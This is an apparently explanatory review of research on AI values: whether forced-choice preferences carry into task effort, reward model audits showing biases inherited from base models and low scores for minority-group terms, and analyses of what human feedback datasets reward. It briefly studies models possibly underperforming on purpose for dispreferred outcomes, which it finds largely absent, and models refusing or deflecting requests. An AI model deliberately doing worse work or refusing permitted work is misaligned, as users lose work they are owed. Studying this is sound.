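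Models can refuse a request when they answer freely instead of picking from set options. OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than the other models, while Claude models tended to explain themselves or offer an alternative. For example, three Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's dead father and offered comfort instead. On the requests with high disagreement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied less than 10% of the time.

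But a refusal can come from a safeguard outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a safety classifier that Anthropic deployed with the model to block dangerous biology content. An evaluator who counted this refusal as the model choosing safety over learning would mostly be measuring the classifier's effect, not the model's values.

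### Do the choices carry over to open-ended work?

Mazeika and colleagues took a first step beyond forced choices by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences do not depend on the letters A and B. However, the model is still explicitly asked for a preference, which is rarely true when it writes an essay or a report.

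Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this kind of research. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the preferences were as orderly as in the earlier research.

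The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The promised outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

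| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry written with the change |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% |

Models did not produce noticeably better work for the outcomes they preferred. The margin of error runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. The improvement from asking for more effort also shows that the models could have written better entries and that the judges would have noticed. The models' work got worse when the money went to harmful causes, so they were not simply ignoring what it was for.

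The experiment covers only one way values could affect behaviour. A conscientious translator may care a great deal about which of two charities receives a donation and still translate equally well for both. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcome saved lives, so a model would have had little reason to hold back. Zhou and Ackerman show that a model need not work harder for an outcome it prefers in a forced choice, but a biased model could still favour one nationality when recommending where to send aid.

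There is some evidence for that kind of influence. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice about donations closely resembles the original test, since the model again must say which of several causes is better. The preferences seem to carry over to such decisions more reliably than to the quality of unrelated work. An evaluator worried about biased allocation of aid could therefore give the model a realistic budget and a list of applicants, change only the applicants' nationalities, and compare how much each receives.

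## Reward models as scorers of values

The preferences that language models show in forced choices come partly from training. This training usually uses a reward model, which learns from raters' stored comparisons to score responses automatically. Researchers have audited reward models to find out which of the raters' values the scores reflect and what else affects those scores.

### One number for several values

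Developers adjust a reward model to minimise this penalty, averaged over the stored comparisons:

penalty = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the answer the rater chose scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

Developers then train a language model to raise the score, so the score must be a single number that counts every change to an answer as better or worse overall. A change that makes the advice about the expense claims kinder but less candid can count as an improvement only if the score contains an exchange rate between kindness and candour. Suppose each unit of candour adds 2 points and each unit of kindness adds 1. An answer with 1 unit of candour and 3 of kindness gets 5 points, as does one with 2 of candour and 1 of kindness, so they cannot be distinguished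 by score alone. When raters disagree about the exchange rate, the score also combines their views into a single compromise, which in the simplest case follows the Borda count.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, including answers that nobody would write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments from which language models build text. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 of them, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a leaderboard that tests whether reward models give the better of two answers the higher score.

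Two small reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these terms appeared mostly in offensive answers that raters had rejected. If so, the reward models learned to mark down any mention of these groups because raters had rejected insults about them.

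Christian and colleagues then compared the scores with votes on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors did (a Kendall's tau of 0.29), and two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Out of more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked the universe first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the reward models about 6,600th.

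EloEverything's visitors are not a representative sample of the public, and "rank higher" can mean "more important" as well as "better", so some disagreement is expected. It is harder to explain why the items the reward models ranked first included "Unconditional love", "Sports bra" and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

A one-word answer can score highly because the word is familiar or sounds like a suitable reply, as well as because it names something good. "Sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own, scored highly both as the best thing ever and as the worst. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, though this varied between models and questions.

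### Agency and communion

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) raised the question of how the base model, the language model from which a reward model is trained, affects the reward model's judgments. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same ten reward models, using word lists that psychologists had compiled to study human language. One list covers agency, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, or forming relationships with others ("love", "family"). Another covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

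On questions about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap a good deal. If the values were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

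The difference is easier to see among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma-based models, an average of 5 concerned communion and none concerned agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency. Communion words still outnumbered agency words in the Llama-based models' top ten, so their preference for agency is only relative to Gemma-based models.

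The results for the moral concerns are mixed. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst, as expected if they valued care. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of question, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both. This looks more like a general tendency to score these words highly than like a value.

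Size could also have explained the differences, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the base models. A small Gemma and a small Llama showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words, even before any training on human preferences. To find the words that most distinguished one base model from the other, the researchers calculated

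difference = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the chance that Gemma replies with a word and q is the chance that Llama does. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the list. If Gemma replied "Love" half the time and Llama a tenth of the time, the word would get −0.48. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" got a higher value than "Love" in every pair. The gap generally widened as the models grew, so size alone cannot account for it.

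### Same comparisons, different base models

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. They also varied the source and number of comparisons, and later added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Comparisons used in training | Base models | Gap between agency and communion at the end |
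|---|---|---|
| About 77,000 from Skywork | Llama and Gemma | Narrower than at the start, but still open |
| 13,000 to 53,000 from Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Open, but smaller with more data |
| 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Much reduced |
| 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Qwen and either of the others | Still open |
| More than 630,000 from several sources (another team's models) | Llama and Gemma | Large |

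The source of the comparisons made little difference. In the Skywork runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap did not narrow at all.

The last row does not prove that 630,000 comparisons are too few. The other team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its biases. The researchers' method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so training all the weights might remove more of the bias. The researchers also tested only small models.

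The bias probably persists because the penalty depends only on the answers raters compared. If raters seldom chose between an answer that stressed freedom and one that stressed love, the penalty is nearly the same whichever one the reward model scores higher, so the ranking depends on the tendency the reward model inherited from the base model.

A reward score therefore reflects both what raters chose and what the base model already contained. If two reward models trained in the same way on the same comparisons disagree, the raters cannot be the source of the disagreement. An evaluator could train reward models from two or more base models and attribute a verdict to the raters only where the scores agree. The agreement could still come from the base models, since they learn from similar text. Comparing published reward models is even less informative, because many share a base model. In December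 2024, Llama 3 models were the base for half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025).

The inherited bias can also enter the finished chatbot twice. In the idealised form of the training that Christian and colleagues describe,

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × exp(β × score)

where β sets how strongly training follows the score. If the chatbot and its reward model both started from Gemma, "love" has an advantage in the chance before training and another in the score.

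### Whose opinions score highest

Word lists do not show whose views a reward model's scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. Each reward model scored every possible reply to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

share of reply k = exp(r_k) / sum over all replies j of exp(r_j)

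Elle then measured how close these shares were to the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some reward models were closer to people overall than others, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order of closeness (an average rank correlation of 0.67). They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the furthest away.

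Converting scores into shares makes these results hard to interpret. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the scores by ten keeps their order but gives 37%, 33% and 30%. Nearly equal shares are fairly close to those of any group whose members disagree, so a reward model with tightly spaced scores can look representative without having learned anyone's opinions. The same effect could make certain groups the closest match for every reward model, if their members' answers are spread more evenly.

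Elle also added descriptions of a group to the prompt, for example by telling the reward model to answer as a woman would. This had very little effect on how closely the scores matched that group's opinions, so a developer using these seven models could not make up for a neglected group by naming it in the prompt. Newer models may respond better, since most of the data date from 2024 and the reward models are older than those in the word-list studies.

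### Learning the value or the surface feature

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) prompted nine chat models with example comparisons in which a value and a surface feature always favored the same answer. They then used comparisons in which the two favored different answers to find out which one the models followed. They did not test reward models.

In each test, the model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In every choice, the option that serves a particular value also has a particular surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its behaviour. The researchers then swap the features, and the model must predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but never changes, or one that corrects past errors and adapts.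 If it predicts the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value.

The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and Schwartz's theory of basic values. Ordinary people helped select features that seemed shallow and on which neither side was clearly better.

Over about 105,000 predictions, the models followed the value 30% of the time, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse overall, and the smaller model followed the value more often in three of five pairs. Llama 3 8B followed it 37% of the time and Llama 3 70B 24%, but the larger of two Gemini models followed it more often than the smaller (40% against 34%). Giving the models more examples made no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the overall rate to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

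A rate of 30% does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly. Predicting that the user likes adaptable tools is just as sound an inference from the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, but they respond that the rate rose only to 33% when they explicitly told the models to follow it. The models also did well when the researchers named the values, which suggests that the models have trouble working out the value from a series of choices.

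People who checked the dataset predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred. Giving them the models' version of the test would show whether 30% is unusually low. The benchmark also does not show how reward models behave after training on many thousands of comparisons, though its design would be well suited to testing them. An auditor could train a reward model on pairs in which honest answers are always formal, then see whether it scores an honest informal answer above a dishonest formal one.

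### What the stored comparisons contain

Auditors can also examine the comparisons before anyone trains on them. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of values from philosophy and related fields. Five researchers used them to label 6,501 texts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The team then trained RoBERTa, which Pasch also used to sort Arena's answers, on these labels and used it to sort all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, with an accuracy of about 80%.

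| Share of texts | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets emphasise useful information and neglect values such as justice. But the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF have almost identical shares of each value, so the labels cannot explain why raters chose one answer over the other. The labels mostly record the topic; for example, a question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking, and one about buying a slave counts as justice, whatever the raters thought of the answers.

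The classifier was also poorly suited to detecting a difference. It processed at most 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words, and the two versions of a conversation in HH-RLHF differ only in the last answer. In long conversations, it may never have reached that answer. It also gave each text a single label, so a conversation about both a patient's rights and her wellbeing could count towards only one of them.

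The scarcity of some topics still matters. The 1.8% of comparisons that concern justice or rights number about 3,000, and they must cover everything from privacy to the treatment of animals. On such topics, a reward model can learn little from the raters, and the base model probably has the most influence.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied what distinguishes the answers that raters chose. Their method has three steps:

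1. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference with about four features out of 32.
2. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on other pairs.
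3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The last step resembles Arena's style control but doesn't require deciding in advance which features to measure. The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
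|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

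The recurring preferences across datasets were for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, neither of which is much of a moral value. The datasets conflict on other features. Arena's voters marked down refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters marked down compliance with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix datasets, and a reward model trained on both Arena and HH-RLHF has to fit contradictory judgments with a single score.

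A reader could easily mistake a pattern like the sustainability result for a value. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental protection is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters were objecting to a digression. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of the environment, even in reply to someone who wants to reduce their carbon emissions.

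The features account for about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. They also matched 60% of raters' written reasons, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those absent in the pair. This is good evidence that the method finds much of what raters respond to. But the features only correlate with raters' choices, and a short description rarely covers everything that activates a feature. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses language models to compress a dataset into a written list of principles, which is easier to read. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences, including one among Arena voters for unsafe answers.

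A developer who finds such a preference can change it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes, and it scored 8.9% on safety questions where random guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest contrast between a refusal and an unsafe answer, and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other kinds of question. On requests like these, the new scores reflect the researchers' judgment about what a chatbot should refuse, because the voters had chosen the opposite.
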